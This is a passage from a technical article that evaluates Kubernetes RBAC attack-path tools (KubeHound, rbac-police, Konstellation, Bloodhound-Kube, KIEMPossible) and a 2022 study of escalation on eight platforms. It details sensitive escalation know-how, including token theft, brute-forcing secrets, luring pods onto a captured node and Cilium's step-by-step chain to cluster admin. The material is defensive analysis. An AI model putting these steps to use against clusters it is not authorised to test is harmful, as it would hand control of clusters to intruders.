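Next, the program stores the objects temporarily in MongoDB, a document database, and rearranges them for the searches that follow. It merges each binding with its role into a permission set. It also copies settings that matter for container escapes from the pod to its containers, because Kubernetes lets an administrator set some of them on the pod and others on the container. Later steps then have to check only the container, according to pkg.go.dev.

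KubeHound then builds each type of edge separately. For POD_EXEC, it searches for permission sets that allow running commands in pods. It links each set to the pods in a namespace if the permission covers only that namespace, or to every pod if the permission covers the whole cluster. Most edge types don't depend on one another, so KubeHound can build them in parallel. A few types require other edges to exist first, so it builds them last.

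This stage records only single steps. It does not need the repeated passes used to calculate reachable authority, because users find the chains later by searching the graph. Each edge starts from one vertex, so it is hard to represent an escalation that needs two permissions held by different identities, such as requesting a certificate and approving it.

KubeHound stores the finished graph in JanusGraph, a graph database queried in a language called Gremlin. Gremlin is hard to learn, so the developers added more than 20 shortcuts for common searches. The shortcut for critical paths follows edges outward from the chosen starting points without visiting any vertex twice, and stops when it reaches a critical asset or has followed ten edges. The count therefore leaves out longer chains, even though they would give an intruder the same control.

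Fox and colleagues report that KubeHound can collect data from a cluster of 100,000 containers in under five minutes and build its graph in under 30 minutes. According to the talk, a prototype took ten hours to ingest 25,000 pods, and version 1.0 took one hour. Datadog's chief technology officer then objected that a cluster of 1,000 nodes, each linked to every other, has about a million edges, and that even a phone should process about ten million a second. The developers revised the code and cut the time for building a graph from 35 minutes to 30 seconds. They didn't give the size of that graph, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figures.

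### A cluster with 66,984 critical paths

The announcement demonstrates KubeHound on what its authors call a fictional small cluster, with 85 nodes, 827 pods and 1,982 containers. The search for critical paths returns very different counts depending on where it starts:

| Starting points | Critical paths |
|---|---|
| All containers | 66,984 |
| One container for each name | 771 |
| Endpoints open only inside the cluster | 24,852 |
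| Endpoints on an external port, subject to firewall rules | 24,792 |
| Endpoints exposed outside the cluster | 20 |

The first count averages about 34 paths per container, which is far too many to read. Many of these paths are duplicates, since a deployment may run dozens of identical pods, each with its own copy of every path. Keeping one container per name reduces the count to 771 paths, which could involve far fewer containers.

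Merging containers by name can also hide attack paths. Two containers with the same name may run on different nodes, and an intruder who escapes from one may find a powerful token that isn't on the other node. If the query keeps only the container with no critical path, the other container's path disappears from the results. Unrelated programs may also share a generic name such as *agent*. The 771 paths are a sensible place to start, but a program that doesn't appear in them isn't necessarily safe.

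The 20 paths from external endpoints are the easiest for an intruder to use, because they can start from outside the cluster. They end at two roles, *cluster-admin* and *kubeadm:get-nodes*. The second is an odd choice of critical asset, because its own permissions are far weaker than those of *cluster-admin*. The cluster setup tool kubeadm creates it so that a new machine can read node objects before joining. Some of the paths that KubeHound counts as critical may therefore not give full control.

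Another query finds that 6 of 846 services, or 0.7 percent, have a critical path. The shortest has four hops, or edges. Fox and colleagues suggest that more hops make an attack harder, and that administrators could compare clusters by this number. But hops can vary in difficulty, from breaking into a web server to holding a permission that a binding already grants. In a four-hop path through a stolen token, for example, the intruder exploits the endpoint, finds a volume, reads the token in it and uses the token's permissions. Once inside the container, the intruder may only need to read a file to complete the remaining hops.

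KubeHound can also help after a break-in. In another part of the example, an intruder has taken over a container called JobScheduler. A search finds no critical path from it, but finds two ways to escape to a node. A further search narrows the investigation from 300 different containers to 14, including JobScheduler. Because that search stops at the first other container on each path, investigators would have to repeat it from each of the 14 to find everything the intruder could reach.

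The announcement's counts illustrate how the queries work, but they aren't consistent measurements of one cluster. The query that first returns 66,984 paths later returns 64,964, and a comment beside the second figure describes it as a count from service endpoints, although the query starts from all containers. The 20 paths from external endpoints become 18 when another query groups them by type. One output lists eight combinations of service and port with a critical path, while the later count finds six services. The announcement doesn't explain these differences, which may come from running the queries at different times. Some of the output was also evidently edited, since a search for WordPress images returns images named *fakeApp*.

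### Testing the proposed fix

In the same example, KubeHound groups the 18 paths from public services. Sixteen contain an edge called TOKEN_BRUTEFORCE, in which an intruder guesses the names of secrets to find service account tokens, and the other two go through container escapes. Fox and colleagues propose detecting and automatically blocking the guessing, which they say would remove more than 88 percent of critical paths from public services and 14 percent of those in the whole cluster.

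The first figure is 16 divided by 18, or 88.9 percent. For the second, they searched again with some edges excluded and found 56,281 paths instead of 64,964. The reduction is

(64,964 − 56,281) / 64,964 = 8,683 / 64,964 ≈ 13.4 percent,

slightly less than they state. Measured against the earlier total of 66,984, it would be 16 percent.

The second search also excluded TOKEN_LIST edges, which represent identities that may list secrets. The proposed fix wouldn't block listing, because it relies on detecting a flood of guesses and listing takes very few requests. Some of the 8,683 paths may depend on listing alone, but the announcement doesn't count them separately. It also doesn't repeat the search from public services without the excluded edges, so the 88.9 percent comes only from counting labels.

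### Paths and the containers behind them

Even an accurate percentage of paths removed doesn't measure how many containers are safer. Suppose three internet-facing containers run on one node, and an intruder in any of them can escape to the node. Pods belonging to ten service accounts also run there, so the intruder can read ten tokens. One account, *deployer*, holds *cluster-admin*. The other nine can each read a secret that contains a permanent token for *deployer*. Each internet-facing container then has ten critical paths, one through *deployer*'s token on the node and nine through the secret, so there are 30 in all.

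| Change | Critical paths | Internet-facing containers that can reach cluster admin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 |
| Delete the permanent token | 3 | 3 |
| Stop one container from escaping | 20 | 2 |
| Move *deployer* to a node of its own | 27 | 3 |
| Delete the token and move *deployer* | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the permanent token removes 90 percent of the paths but protects none of the containers, because *deployer*'s other token is still on the node. Stopping one container from escaping removes only a third of the paths but protects that container. Moving *deployer* looks nearly useless by itself, but doing it and deleting the token protects all three containers.

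If *P*(*c*) is the number of critical paths from container *c*, KubeHound's path count is the sum of *P*(*c*) over all containers. The number of containers that can reach cluster admin is

*R* = the number of containers *c* with *P*(*c*) > 0.

A fix reduces *R* only if it brings *P*(*c*) to zero for at least one container. The proposed fix leaves 56,281 paths, so *R* is not zero, but anywhere from a small fraction to all of the 1,982 containers might still have a path.

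*R* is also easier to compute. A search that works backward from the critical assets can mark every vertex that leads to them while examining each edge at most once. The number of paths, by contrast, can grow much faster than the graph. A chain of five stages with three interchangeable options at each contains 3⁵ = 243 paths. Removing one option leaves 2 × 3⁴ = 162, a third fewer, but an intruder can still reach the end.

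The path count can rise when security has not changed. If a shop runs more copies of a web server before a holiday, each copy adds its own set of paths, and an administrator who tracks the count could mistake the increase for growing risk. The proportion of distinct programs with a critical path would be a steadier measure, provided that the administrator checks all copies of each program before treating it as safe.

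KubeHound can compute *R* because one of its shortcuts selects only starting points with at least one critical path. The announcement uses this shortcut for its count of 6 out of 846 services but gives no equivalent count for containers, before or after the fix. According to SpecterOps' *graph view*, BloodHound's commercial edition reports a similar measure, the number of exposed identities.

For the public services, the list of paths does allow an estimate. If the fix removed the 16 token-guessing paths, two paths would remain, so at most two endpoints could still reach a critical asset, down from six. This reduction depends on those 16 paths actually involving guessed secrets.

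### The token-guessing edge

KubeHound's reference page *TOKEN BRUTEFORCE* describes an identity that is allowed to *get* secrets but not *list* them. It can read any secret in its scope if it knows the secret's full name. Older versions of Kubernetes created a secret for every service account and named it after the account, with five random characters at the end. An intruder who knew the account's name only had to guess those characters.

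The characters come from a set of 27 that leaves out vowels and several digits. *enumeration from a pod*, a guide for security testers, counts 27⁵ = 14,348,907 possible endings and suggests that an intruder could find the right one in a couple of hours. Trying them all in two hours would require almost 2,000 requests a second. At 100 a second, KubeHound's limit for its own collector, a full search would take about 40 hours and an intruder would succeed after 20 on average. Knowing the names of more accounts wouldn't shorten the search for any one of them, because each guess tests a single account.

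Fox and colleagues estimate that the attack takes hundreds of thousands of requests. That seems too low, since 500,000 guesses would have only a 3.5 percent chance of finding a particular secret, and the average search would take about 7.2 million. The larger figure supports their argument that administrators can detect the attack, because so many failed requests from one identity would stand out in the API server's logs. In those versions, though, an intruder who could also read pods didn't need to guess, because a pod's settings included the name of the secret that held its token.

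Kubernetes stopped creating these secrets automatically in version 1.24, released in May 2022, 17 months before KubeHound's release. In a cluster set up since then, administrators choose the names of any secrets they create for tokens, so the calculation with five random characters no longer applies. A name might be easy to guess from a program's installation guide, or it might be practically impossible to guess. Clusters upgraded from older versions could still contain the old secrets, although later Kubernetes releases disable and eventually delete those that go unused for a long time.

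KubeHound's edge for reading secrets doesn't reflect this change. According to the conditions listed on pkg.go.dev for version 1.6.4, KubeHound looks for roles that allow reading secrets and for identities within their scope, but it doesn't check whether any secret contains a token for those identities. The edge for listing secrets works the same way. In a modern cluster, KubeHound can therefore report paths to accounts whose tokens aren't stored in any secret.

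In the previous section's four-account example, *scanner* may list secrets in every namespace, and deleting *installer*'s permanent token removed the critical path. Under KubeHound's conditions, the graph would still contain an edge from *scanner*'s permissions to *installer*, so it would show the path even after administrators had fixed the problem. The edge would be correct only if *scanner* could also create secrets. Version 1.6.5 began to flag the secrets that pods mount, according to Kastl, but the list of changes includes no correction to the token edges.

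Another problem with the 16 paths in the announcement is that each goes from a container to a volume and then along TOKEN_BRUTEFORCE to an identity. But TOKEN_BRUTEFORCE starts at a permission set, according to both the reference page and the code that pkg.go.dev documents for a version before 1.0. The edge from a volume to an identity is TOKEN_STEAL. *TOKEN STEAL* describes it as an intruder reading a token from a mounted volume, which requires neither guessing nor permission to read secrets.

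The label in the announcement is therefore probably wrong. If so, blocking requests for secrets wouldn't remove any of the 16 paths, and the estimated improvement for public services would disappear. The right fix would depend on whose tokens the volumes contain. The volumes more likely give access to the node directory where the kubelet keeps other pods' tokens than to the container's own token. KubeHound links containers directly to their own service accounts, which would have produced a three-hop path, but the shortest path has four hops. If the volumes do expose that directory, administrators would need to stop public-facing containers from mounting it.

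### What a snapshot leaves out

KubeHound analyses the cluster as it was when the collector ran, but Kubernetes keeps starting, stopping and replacing pods. When a node fails or someone updates a program, the replacement pods may start on any suitable node. In the announcement's example, JobScheduler could escape to a node but had no critical path. If Kubernetes later placed a pod with a *cluster-admin* token on that node, JobScheduler would gain a critical path without anyone changing a role, a binding or JobScheduler itself.

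A snapshot includes only the pods that exist when the collector runs, but an intruder who controls a node for a week can copy the tokens of every pod that runs there during that time, even those that exist for only a few minutes. The bookshop's *indexer*, for example, starts a pod every night, and a collector that runs at noon won't find it. Administrators could run KubeHound at different times and combine the results, or look for every node where a powerful pod is allowed to run. The second method includes nodes where the pod hasn't run yet.

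Some conditions don't appear in the objects that KubeHound collects. A firewall outside the cluster may block an endpoint that looks open, and the program behind it may have no exploitable flaw. Conversely, an intruder may know of a flaw in the node's operating system that allows an escape from a container with safe settings. The graph can also contain a pod-creation edge that admission control would block, because the edge's only documented condition is permission to create pods.

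KubeHound counts every edge equally, whether the attack takes millions of guesses or one file read. Terriac and colleagues planned to add weights for how long an attack takes, how easy it is and how easily defenders would notice it. Without these weights, the shortest path isn't necessarily the one an intruder would choose.

Comparing two snapshots of a cluster can mislead if someone has upgraded KubeHound in between. Version 1.6.5 corrected the conditions for one container escape, so the number of paths KubeHound finds could change even if the cluster had not. To measure the effect of a fix to the cluster, an administrator would have to analyse both snapshots with the same version.

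A snapshot also can't show whether anyone has used a path. The API server's audit log can show an identity listing secrets or creating a pod, if administrators have configured it to record those requests. But reading a token from a node's disk doesn't require a request to the API server, so investigators need records from the node to detect that step.

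## RBAC auditors and other graph tools

KubeHound is one of several free tools that look for dangerous permissions in a cluster. An auditor such as rbac-police checks each identity against a list of known risks. Graph tools such as Konstellation and Bloodhound-Kube search for chains, as KubeHound does, but also cover impersonation, which KubeHound leaves out. A usage analyser such as KIEMPossible reads the audit log to find unused permissions.

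Suppose a delivery company has a cluster with 20 namespaces. A program that looks for badly stored passwords uses the service account *security-reader*, which can get and list secrets in every namespace. A monitoring program uses the service account *node-proxy*, which can access nodes/proxy on every node and has a permanent token stored in a secret in the *monitoring* namespace. A DaemonSet uses the service account *balancer*, which can delete pods and change the status of nodes. All three programs use these permissions daily. Maria, an engineer, is in the *support* group, which can read and delete deployments in the *parcels* namespace. She reads them often but has never deleted one.

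Judging by their documentation, three of the tools would report the following:

| Identity | rbac-police | Konstellation | KIEMPossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *security-reader* | can read secrets | can steal *node-proxy*'s token and control the nodes | permissions in use |
| *node-proxy* | can run commands through the kubelets | exposed to theft by *security-reader* | permissions in use |
| *balancer* | can pull other pods onto its own node | nothing, unless an analyst writes a query for it | permissions in use |
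| Maria | nothing | her group, but not her | a member of *support* who has never deleted a deployment |

### Matching permissions against a list

Avrahami and Ben Hai of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, introduced rbac-police in a 2022 conference talk, *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*. They had found no public list of the permissions an attacker could abuse. They sorted such permissions into four classes, by whether they let an attacker change identities or permissions, obtain tokens, run code on pods and nodes, or move pods between nodes.

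The program collects the permissions of service accounts, pods and nodes from the API server or loads them from a saved file. It tests them against about 20 policies written in Rego, a policy language. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Evaluate the RBAC permissions of serviceaccounts, pods and nodes in Kubernetes clusters*, each policy detects a different attack path. The output lists each violated policy, its severity, and the service accounts that violate it, with their pods. Administrators can write more policies, for example to cover custom resources, which are object types that installed programs add to the Kubernetes API.

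An intruder who has both of *balancer*'s permissions can make every other node appear full and then delete a pod, though neither permission looks alarming by itself. Kubernetes starts the replacement on the intruder's node, where the intruder can read the new pod's token. A policy can check for this pair because someone has already worked out the attack. A graph may hold the same two permissions, but finding the attack there requires a query that combines them. None of the queries in Praetorian's article on Konstellation combines them.

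An option in rbac-police restricts the results to service accounts that exist on all nodes. *Balancer* would stay in the list because its DaemonSet puts its token within reach of an intruder on any node. *Security-reader* runs on only one node and would drop out, so a team using only the shorter list would miss it. Even the full list shows *security-reader* and *node-proxy* as separate entries, without connecting them.

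### Searching for chains

The security company Praetorian developed Konstellation, and its *Introducing Konstellation, for Kubernetes RBAC Analysis* (2023) describes the tool's three modes. The first requests every resource type that the API server offers, the second loads the results into the graph database Neo4j, and the third runs queries, more than 40 of which come with the tool. Because the data determines the graph's structure, custom resources also become vertices. Learnk8s, a Kubernetes training company, notes that a comprehensive audit has to include them.

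Praetorian's *Konstellation* (2023) gives the chain from *security-reader* to the nodes. Its query finds an identity whose role can read a secret containing the token of another service account that can use nodes/proxy. It returns the whole path, so an administrator can see that a program with read-only permissions can take control of the nodes. KIEMPossible would miss this chain because both accounts use their permissions every day.

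Konstellation links each service account to the secret that stores its token. If the company deletes *node-proxy*'s secret and collects the data again, the path disappears from its graph, whereas KubeHound could still report it. Praetorian also recommends using Pod Security admission to block broad permission to read secrets, but that wouldn't break the chain because read requests bypass admission control.

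Praetorian's query can still return false paths because it follows the link from an identity to its role without checking the binding's scope. If the company used a RoleBinding to the same ClusterRole to limit *security-reader* to secrets in the *parcels* namespace, the query could still connect *security-reader* to the token in *monitoring*. An analyst would have to add a condition on the binding to exclude that path.

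Praetorian didn't want to maintain a separate query for every permission that a thief might gain, so it wrote a general one. For each account *b* whose token an identity *a* can read, the query lists

gained(*a*, *b*) = *P*(*b*) \ *P*(*a*),

the permissions that *b* has and *a* lacks, compared for each resource. For *security-reader* and *node-proxy*, the result is access to nodes/proxy. This is similar to a single pass of the calculation of reachable authority, restricted to stolen tokens. It doesn't go on to work out what the thief could do with the gained permissions, so longer chains need further queries. It also leaves out thieves in kube-system, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components, although an intruder may well take over a program there.

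### One binding in Bloodhound-Kube

IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* presents a newer graph tool, published in 2026. Its author, Don Cowan, designed the tool to produce files for BloodHound, so that security teams can explore a cluster in the program they already use for Windows networks. A collector requests objects from the API server and uses simple rule functions to turn them into vertices and links.

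A single RoleBinding produces several relationships. In the delivery company's cluster, a binding called *support-parcels* gives the group *support* a role called *deployment-manager*. The tool would record it as follows:

| What the tool records | In this example |
|---|---|
| The binding identifies its subject | *support-parcels* to *support* |
| The role connects to the binding | *deployment-manager* to *support-parcels* |
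| The role's vertex stores its permissions as attributes | read and delete deployments |
| The role connects directly to the subject | *deployment-manager* to *support* |

The last link repeats information in the first two, but it lets a query go from the group to its role in one step instead of two. The user guide for Praetorian's *Konstellation* describes a similar shortcut. A query must still check the binding to determine where a ClusterRole's permissions apply.

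In one of IBM's two example attacks, an intruder takes over a pod whose service account is allowed to create RoleBindings, and binds the account to a stronger role. The example doesn't mention that the API server rejects such a binding unless the account also has the *bind* permission on that role, so anyone who finds such a path should check for *bind* before treating it as real.

Cowan says the graph doesn't model network reachability in depth, so it can't reliably show whether a firewall or network policy would stop an intruder from moving between two pods. It also doesn't cover the common custom resources of security components, such as the policies of Istio, which manages traffic between services, and it doesn't cover everything that Red Hat's OpenShift adds to Kubernetes. Links to cloud identities are planned but not yet included, so if a pod's service account can also act as an account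 with the cloud provider, the graph won't show that an intruder may be able to read company files stored outside the cluster.

Observed traffic could supply some of the missing network links. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes KuTIE, which draws its edges from Istio's live request counters, so its paths reflect connections that services actually make. But an intruder can also open a connection that no program normally uses, and that connection won't appear in the counters beforehand.

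Cowan warns that queries on clusters with thousands of resources need a lot of computing power, and Praetorian has seen Konstellation use 10 gigabytes of memory while loading a large cluster. Linking roles to individual objects can make a graph very large. If ten roles may get and list each of 2,000 secrets, a graph with one link per verb needs 10 × 2 × 2,000 = 40,000 links for those permissions alone. For each resource type, Konstellation also has a vertex that represents permission on all objects of that type. A query for accounts that can read every secret can use the vertex for secrets instead of examining them one by one.

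### Comparing permissions with use

KIEMPossible addresses a different problem, how to tell whether an identity needs its permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) explains that the program takes roles, bindings and audit logs as input. The program first expands each role into explicit permissions. For example, a rule that allows all eight standard verbs on pods in all 20 namespaces of the delivery company's cluster becomes 160 entries. It then matches these entries to logged requests and stores the time and resource of each permission's last use in a database. A second table shows which workload uses which identity.

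KIEMPossible can also use the logs to find people whom the other tools can't. Kubernetes keeps no list of users, and the binding in *parcels* names only the *support* group. But when Maria sends a request, the log records her name and groups. KIEMPossible can then give her an entry for each of the group's permissions and show that she has never used *delete*. It can't find her until she sends a request within the period that the logs cover. The method doesn't work for groups on Google's hosted Kubernetes, because the logs there don't record groups.

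Palo Alto Networks suggests treating a permission as unnecessary if it goes unused for a number of days that each team chooses for its own cluster. This is safer for service accounts than for people, who work less regularly. Still, a program that restores backups after a disaster may need its permissions only once in several years, so this rule could wrongly mark them as unnecessary. The company expects AI agents to behave less predictably than other programs, but says there has been little research on this.

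A permission marked as used can also be unsafe. The bookshop's *indexer* creates a pod every night, so a usage analyser would keep the permission that starts the chain to *ledger*. An intruder can also make a forgotten permission look necessary by using it, because that updates its last-used date. When an account is suspicious, investigators therefore need to check who made each request and why, as well as when.

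The log may be incomplete, because requests sent directly to a kubelet don't appear in it and customers of hosted Kubernetes services can't see or choose exactly what the provider records. Palo Alto Networks tried every relevant verb on every type of resource at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that all three logged every action, though the providers could change this without telling customers.

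### The collector's own permissions

Each of these tools collects data under an identity, and the API server refuses any request that the identity's permissions don't cover. If the delivery company let a collector read only the namespace where *security-reader* runs, the collector could find the account but not the cluster-wide binding that lets the account read secrets, or *node-proxy*'s token in *monitoring*. The graph would then include *security-reader* but omit its path to the nodes.

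An incomplete graph can make a cluster look safer than it is. *kubesplaining* (2026), the documentation for a tool that combines 41 rules with a graph search, says that the tool gives a warning when a request is refused and then continues. This lets people use it on restricted clusters, but they have to read the warnings before concluding that no path exists. A path might also not appear because, by default, the tool hides findings about Kubernetes' own accounts and stops searching after five steps.

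IBM points out that a graph drawn with narrow permissions shows the cluster as an attacker with the same credentials would see it. Such a graph is useful for planning a security test, but it doesn't measure how far the attacker could get. The bookshop's *indexer* can't list anything in the cluster, so a collector using its token would draw an almost empty graph, even though *indexer* can reach *ledger*.

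Giving the collector wide permissions creates a new risk. A collector needs permission to read secrets in *monitoring* to discover that one contains *node-proxy*'s token, and permission to read all secrets to find every such token. *security-reader* is dangerous because it can read all secrets, so anyone who steals the collector's token could follow the same chain to the nodes. rbac-police also has an optional check that impersonates a node to find out whether NodeRestriction is active, so the identity that runs the check needs permission to impersonate nodes.

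The risk lasts longer if the scanner stays in the cluster. ARMO's *Permissions required* lists the permissions that the company's installation of Kubescape, a widely used scanner, needs. Its main service account can read secrets, roles and bindings across the cluster and create DaemonSets in its own namespace. An intruder who took over the scanner could read every permanent token stored in a secret. If the namespace allowed privileged pods, the intruder could also use a DaemonSet to take control of every node where it ran.

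Administrators can reduce this exposure by running a collector from outside the cluster with a short-lived credential, then analysing the saved data elsewhere. They also have to protect that data. Konstellation keeps all the attributes of the objects it collects, and Bloodhound-Kube writes the raw objects to an extra file. If the collector could read secrets, these copies may include passwords and working tokens. Konstellation's database username and password both default to *neo4j*, so an administrator who leaves them unchanged could expose the contents of the whole cluster to anyone who can connect to the database.

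The API server's audit log can help detect an intruder running a collector. According to IBM, a collector makes large numbers of get and list requests for roles, workloads and secrets, and the log records the identity and address they came from. A team that runs its own collector on a known schedule can look for the same pattern at other times or from another address.

### The missing comparison

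No published test appears to have run rbac-police, Konstellation, Bloodhound-Kube and KIEMPossible on the same cluster, so their relative accuracy is unmeasured. Descriptions of what such tools can find come mainly from their developers. Kubesplaining's documentation, for instance, gives no error rate, though it says that the tool checks each step against the cluster's data and that false positives come from paths that are possible but never used in practice.

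The closest independent work concerns a different kind of tool. Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, tested ten scanners that read manifests, the files in which administrators describe objects before creating them. They wrote 241 manifests covering 79 recommendations, with one deliberate mistake in each. RBAC and service accounts accounted for 26 of the recommendations:

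| Scanner | Built-in rules | RBAC and service account problems detected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 12 |
| Trivy | 169 | 10 |
| Polaris | 44 | 7 |
| Checkov | 113 | 5 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 3 |

The other five scanners each found between zero and five problems. Krieger and colleagues write that no scanner exceeded 40 percent in this category, but by their own figures KICS found 12 of 26, or 46 percent. Either way, the best scanner missed more than half of the problems. More rules didn't guarantee better results, since Kubescape had six times as many as Polaris but found fewer than half as many problems. Checkov, which Avrahami and Ben Hai had recommended for inspecting programs before installation, found only five.

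These results can't be applied to the tools in this section, because Krieger and colleagues excluded any tool that needs a running cluster. Their benchmark also couldn't measure how well a tool finds chains, since each manifest contains only one mistake. A fair test would need a cluster with known chains and with permissions that look dangerous but don't allow escalation, such as a secret-reading ClusterRole bound in a single empty namespace. Researchers could then count the paths each tool missed and the false ones it reported. Testing how well KIEMPossible identifies unused permissions would also require several weeks of realistic activity in the logs.

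## Eight platforms in 2022: from one node to cluster admin

In February 2022, Avrahami and Ben Hai examined eight popular Kubernetes platforms to find out how far an intruder could get after escaping from one container. Microsoft's AKS, Amazon's EKS, Google's GKE and Red Hat's OpenShift provide a whole cluster, while Antrea, Calico, Cilium and Weave Net are add-ons that connect pods over the network. The researchers looked at the programs that the platforms install, whose permissions administrators tend to overlook.

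Avrahami and Ben Hai reported in May 2022 that five of the eight platforms put powerful credentials on every node by default. On four of the eight, an intruder on any node could use these credentials to become a cluster admin in at most a few easy steps. The five were evidently AKS, EKS, OpenShift, Antrea and Cilium. GKE had the same weakness in clusters with Dataplane V2, a networking mode built on Cilium, and counting it would bring the total to six. The study counted platforms rather than clusters, so it doesn't show what share of clusters was exposed.

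### What a captured node is worth

Kubernetes now limits what a kubelet's credentials can do, so Avrahami and Ben Hai argue that an attacker who captures a node gains roughly the permissions of its pods' service accounts. In the abstract of their 2022 talk at KubeCon, a Kubernetes conference, they call the most dangerous of these pods "trampoline pods" because an intruder can bounce from them to the rest of the cluster.

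Suppose a cluster has 40 nodes and one pod with a powerful service account. An intruder who captures a node at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding that pod's token. With five copies of the pod on different nodes, the chance is 5 in 40. If a DaemonSet places a copy on every node, the intruder is certain to find the token.

The token may also be useful outside the cluster. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* warns that if a service account is linked to a role in Amazon's cloud, an intruder can exchange its token for cloud credentials.

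*Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms*, a later report from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, gives three reasons why powerful DaemonSets became common. Early clusters had such weak defaults that few developers worried about RBAC, and developers of later programs copied them. Some permissions cover much more than the task that requires them. Others look harmless but give more power than they appear to. For example, permission to update a pod's status in effect lets its holder delete many pods.

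Unit 42 considers escalation a major threat where several teams or customers share a cluster. For a small cluster that runs a single application, it recommends putting more effort into separating that cluster from others.

### Four classes of permission

To decide which pods were dangerous, Avrahami and Ben Hai classified permissions by the attack they make possible:

| Class | What an intruder can do | Examples |
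|---|---|---|
| Altering authentication or authorization | act as another identity, or change what an identity may do | *impersonate*, *escalate*, *bind*, approving certificates |
| Acquiring tokens | read or issue a service account's token | listing secrets, requesting tokens, creating pods |
| Remote code execution | run code in existing pods or on nodes | running commands in pods, nodes/proxy |
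| Moving pods | bring a pod from another node to the captured one | changing nodes or their status, deleting or evicting pods |

A permission can belong to several classes. Control of mutating webhooks, for example, appears in the first three.

Kubernetes' own list of eleven risky permissions includes examples of the first three classes but has no entry for deleting pods or changing nodes. Both are ordinary maintenance permissions that become escalation edges only because Kubernetes replaces lost pods automatically. The delivery company's *balancer* needed two such permissions to move a pod, one to make the other nodes look full and one to delete the pod.

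An intruder who can update nodes needs no other permission to force out the target pod and close the other nodes to it. The permission covers taints, which are marks that keep pods off a node unless the pods' settings tolerate them. One kind of taint only blocks new pods, while another also evicts pods already running.

This edge exists only for some pods. If no controller manages a pod, Kubernetes won't replace it, and a DaemonSet's replacement pod returns to the same node. The pod's settings must also allow it to run on the captured node. Viossat (2024), in *Getting ahead of the schedule*, defines a pod's domain of feasibility as the set of nodes that its placement rules and the nodes' taints permit. If *D*(*p*) is this set for pod *p*, and the intruder controls node *x* without being able to change these rules, then the pods within reach are at most

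those already on *x*, together with every replaceable pod *p* for which *x* ∈ *D*(*p*).

In a cluster without placement rules, the second group includes every replaceable pod. A graph that links a node only to the pods currently running on it would miss most of these edges.

Viossat shows that administrators need two settings to keep a sensitive pod away from untrusted nodes. A taint keeps other pods off a dedicated node, but the sensitive pod could still start elsewhere unless a rule ties it to nodes with a certain label. The taint is still necessary with that rule, because untrusted pods could otherwise run on the same node. The label should be one that NodeRestriction protects.

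Viossat also found that an intruder can attract pods with only the kubelet's credentials, by misreporting the node's capacity. This is less reliable, because the intruder usually has to wait for Kubernetes to replace the target pod for some other reason, but that does happen during updates and when clusters shrink. The kubelet's credentials are therefore somewhat more useful to an intruder than the 2022 study suggests, and the outcome of an escape depends on how well administrators isolate nodes as well as on RBAC.

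### From Cilium's DaemonSet to cluster admin

Avrahami and Ben Hai demonstrated a full chain in Cilium, which had two relevant programs. Its DaemonSet could delete pods and update the status of nodes. Its operator, a separate program that ran outside the DaemonSet, could list secrets. An intruder who captured a node without the operator on it could proceed as follows:

| Step | What the intruder gains | How | Class |
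|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the DaemonSet's token | it is on every node | none |
| 1 | the operator's token | the DaemonSet's permissions bring the operator's pod to the captured node | moving pods |
| 2 | a built-in controller's token | the operator may list secrets, and one contains this token | acquiring tokens |
| 3 | permissions equal to cluster admin | the controller may add permissions to its own role | altering authorization |

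The controller in the second step copies rules from labelled ClusterRoles into *view*, *edit* and *admin*. It has *escalate* because it must add permissions to roles without holding those permissions itself. Nothing in Cilium's own roles gave control of the cluster, and the chain did not need the remote code execution class.

The second step relied on the token secrets that Kubernetes created automatically before version 1.24. In a newer cluster, the operator probably wouldn't find this token, but it could still find other credentials, so the first step would remain dangerous.

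The permission that started the chain was a mistake. According to Cilium's *helm* (2022), a record of the change that removed it, developers had widened the DaemonSet's role in October 2020 to suit OpenShift. OpenShift's admission check lets a program change an object's ownership record only if the program may also delete the object. The developers wrongly believed that Cilium set such records on pods. The unnecessary permissions stayed until March 2022. A usage analyser such as KIEMPossible might have flagged them, since the program apparently never needed them.

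### Removing, restricting or moving a permission

Cilium could simply remove its DaemonSet's permission to delete pods, because the DaemonSet worked without it. OpenShift's networking DaemonSet used its permission to update nodes, so the developers had to rewrite the function that relied on it before removing the permission. Other platforms kept a permission but limited it to named objects or to one part of an object.

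Removing only one of the two permissions that together let an intruder move pods may leave a slower attack. If a DaemonSet can no longer delete pods but can still make other nodes look full, an intruder can wait for an update to replace the target pod. Administrators should therefore check both permissions.

In clusters with Dataplane V2, Google moved the task of updating pods and nodes from a DaemonSet called anetd to the control plane, the central part of the cluster that includes the API server, and removed the permissions from anetd. Google (2022) also built a scanner for risky permissions in its system pods and made it part of code review. In a hosted service, the control plane doesn't run on the captured node, so the intruder finds no token for the task there. Moving a task to an ordinary pod is less effective if some DaemonSet can still move pods. For example, Cilium's operator was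 already separate from the DaemonSet, but the intruder could reach it anyway.

EKS and AKS had DaemonSets that needed to update nodes, so both platforms kept the permission and restricted its use at admission. Amazon's *aws-node* never needed to change taints, so EKS added a webhook that rejects taint changes requested by the *aws-node* service account. The same rule would have broken Microsoft's *cloud-node-manager*, which needed to taint the node it ran on. The AKS webhook instead identifies the pod that sent the request and rejects updates to any node except the one that pod runs on.

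The two rules give different results for an intruder who has captured node A and uses the DaemonSet's token, judging by Unit 42's description:

| Request | EKS webhook | AKS webhook |
|---|---|---|
| Taint node B | rejects | rejects |
| Taint node A | rejects | allows |
| Change another setting of node B | allows | rejects |

The EKS and AKS rules both stop the intruder from tainting the other nodes to keep pods off them. The EKS rule is easier to apply because it needs only the service account's name and the proposed change, but it still lets the intruder change other settings across the cluster. The AKS rule confines the intruder to one node, but it depends on the pod's name in the token.

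### The state of the fixes

When Avrahami and Ben Hai presented the study at the Black Hat security conference in August 2022, their slides listed AKS as unfixed:

| Platform | Powerful DaemonSet | Fix listed in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AKS | yes | none |
| EKS | yes | version 1.18 and later |
| GKE | with Dataplane V2 | version 1.23.4-gke.900 and later |
| OpenShift | yes | version 4.11 and later |
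| Antrea | yes | version 1.6.1 and an admission policy |
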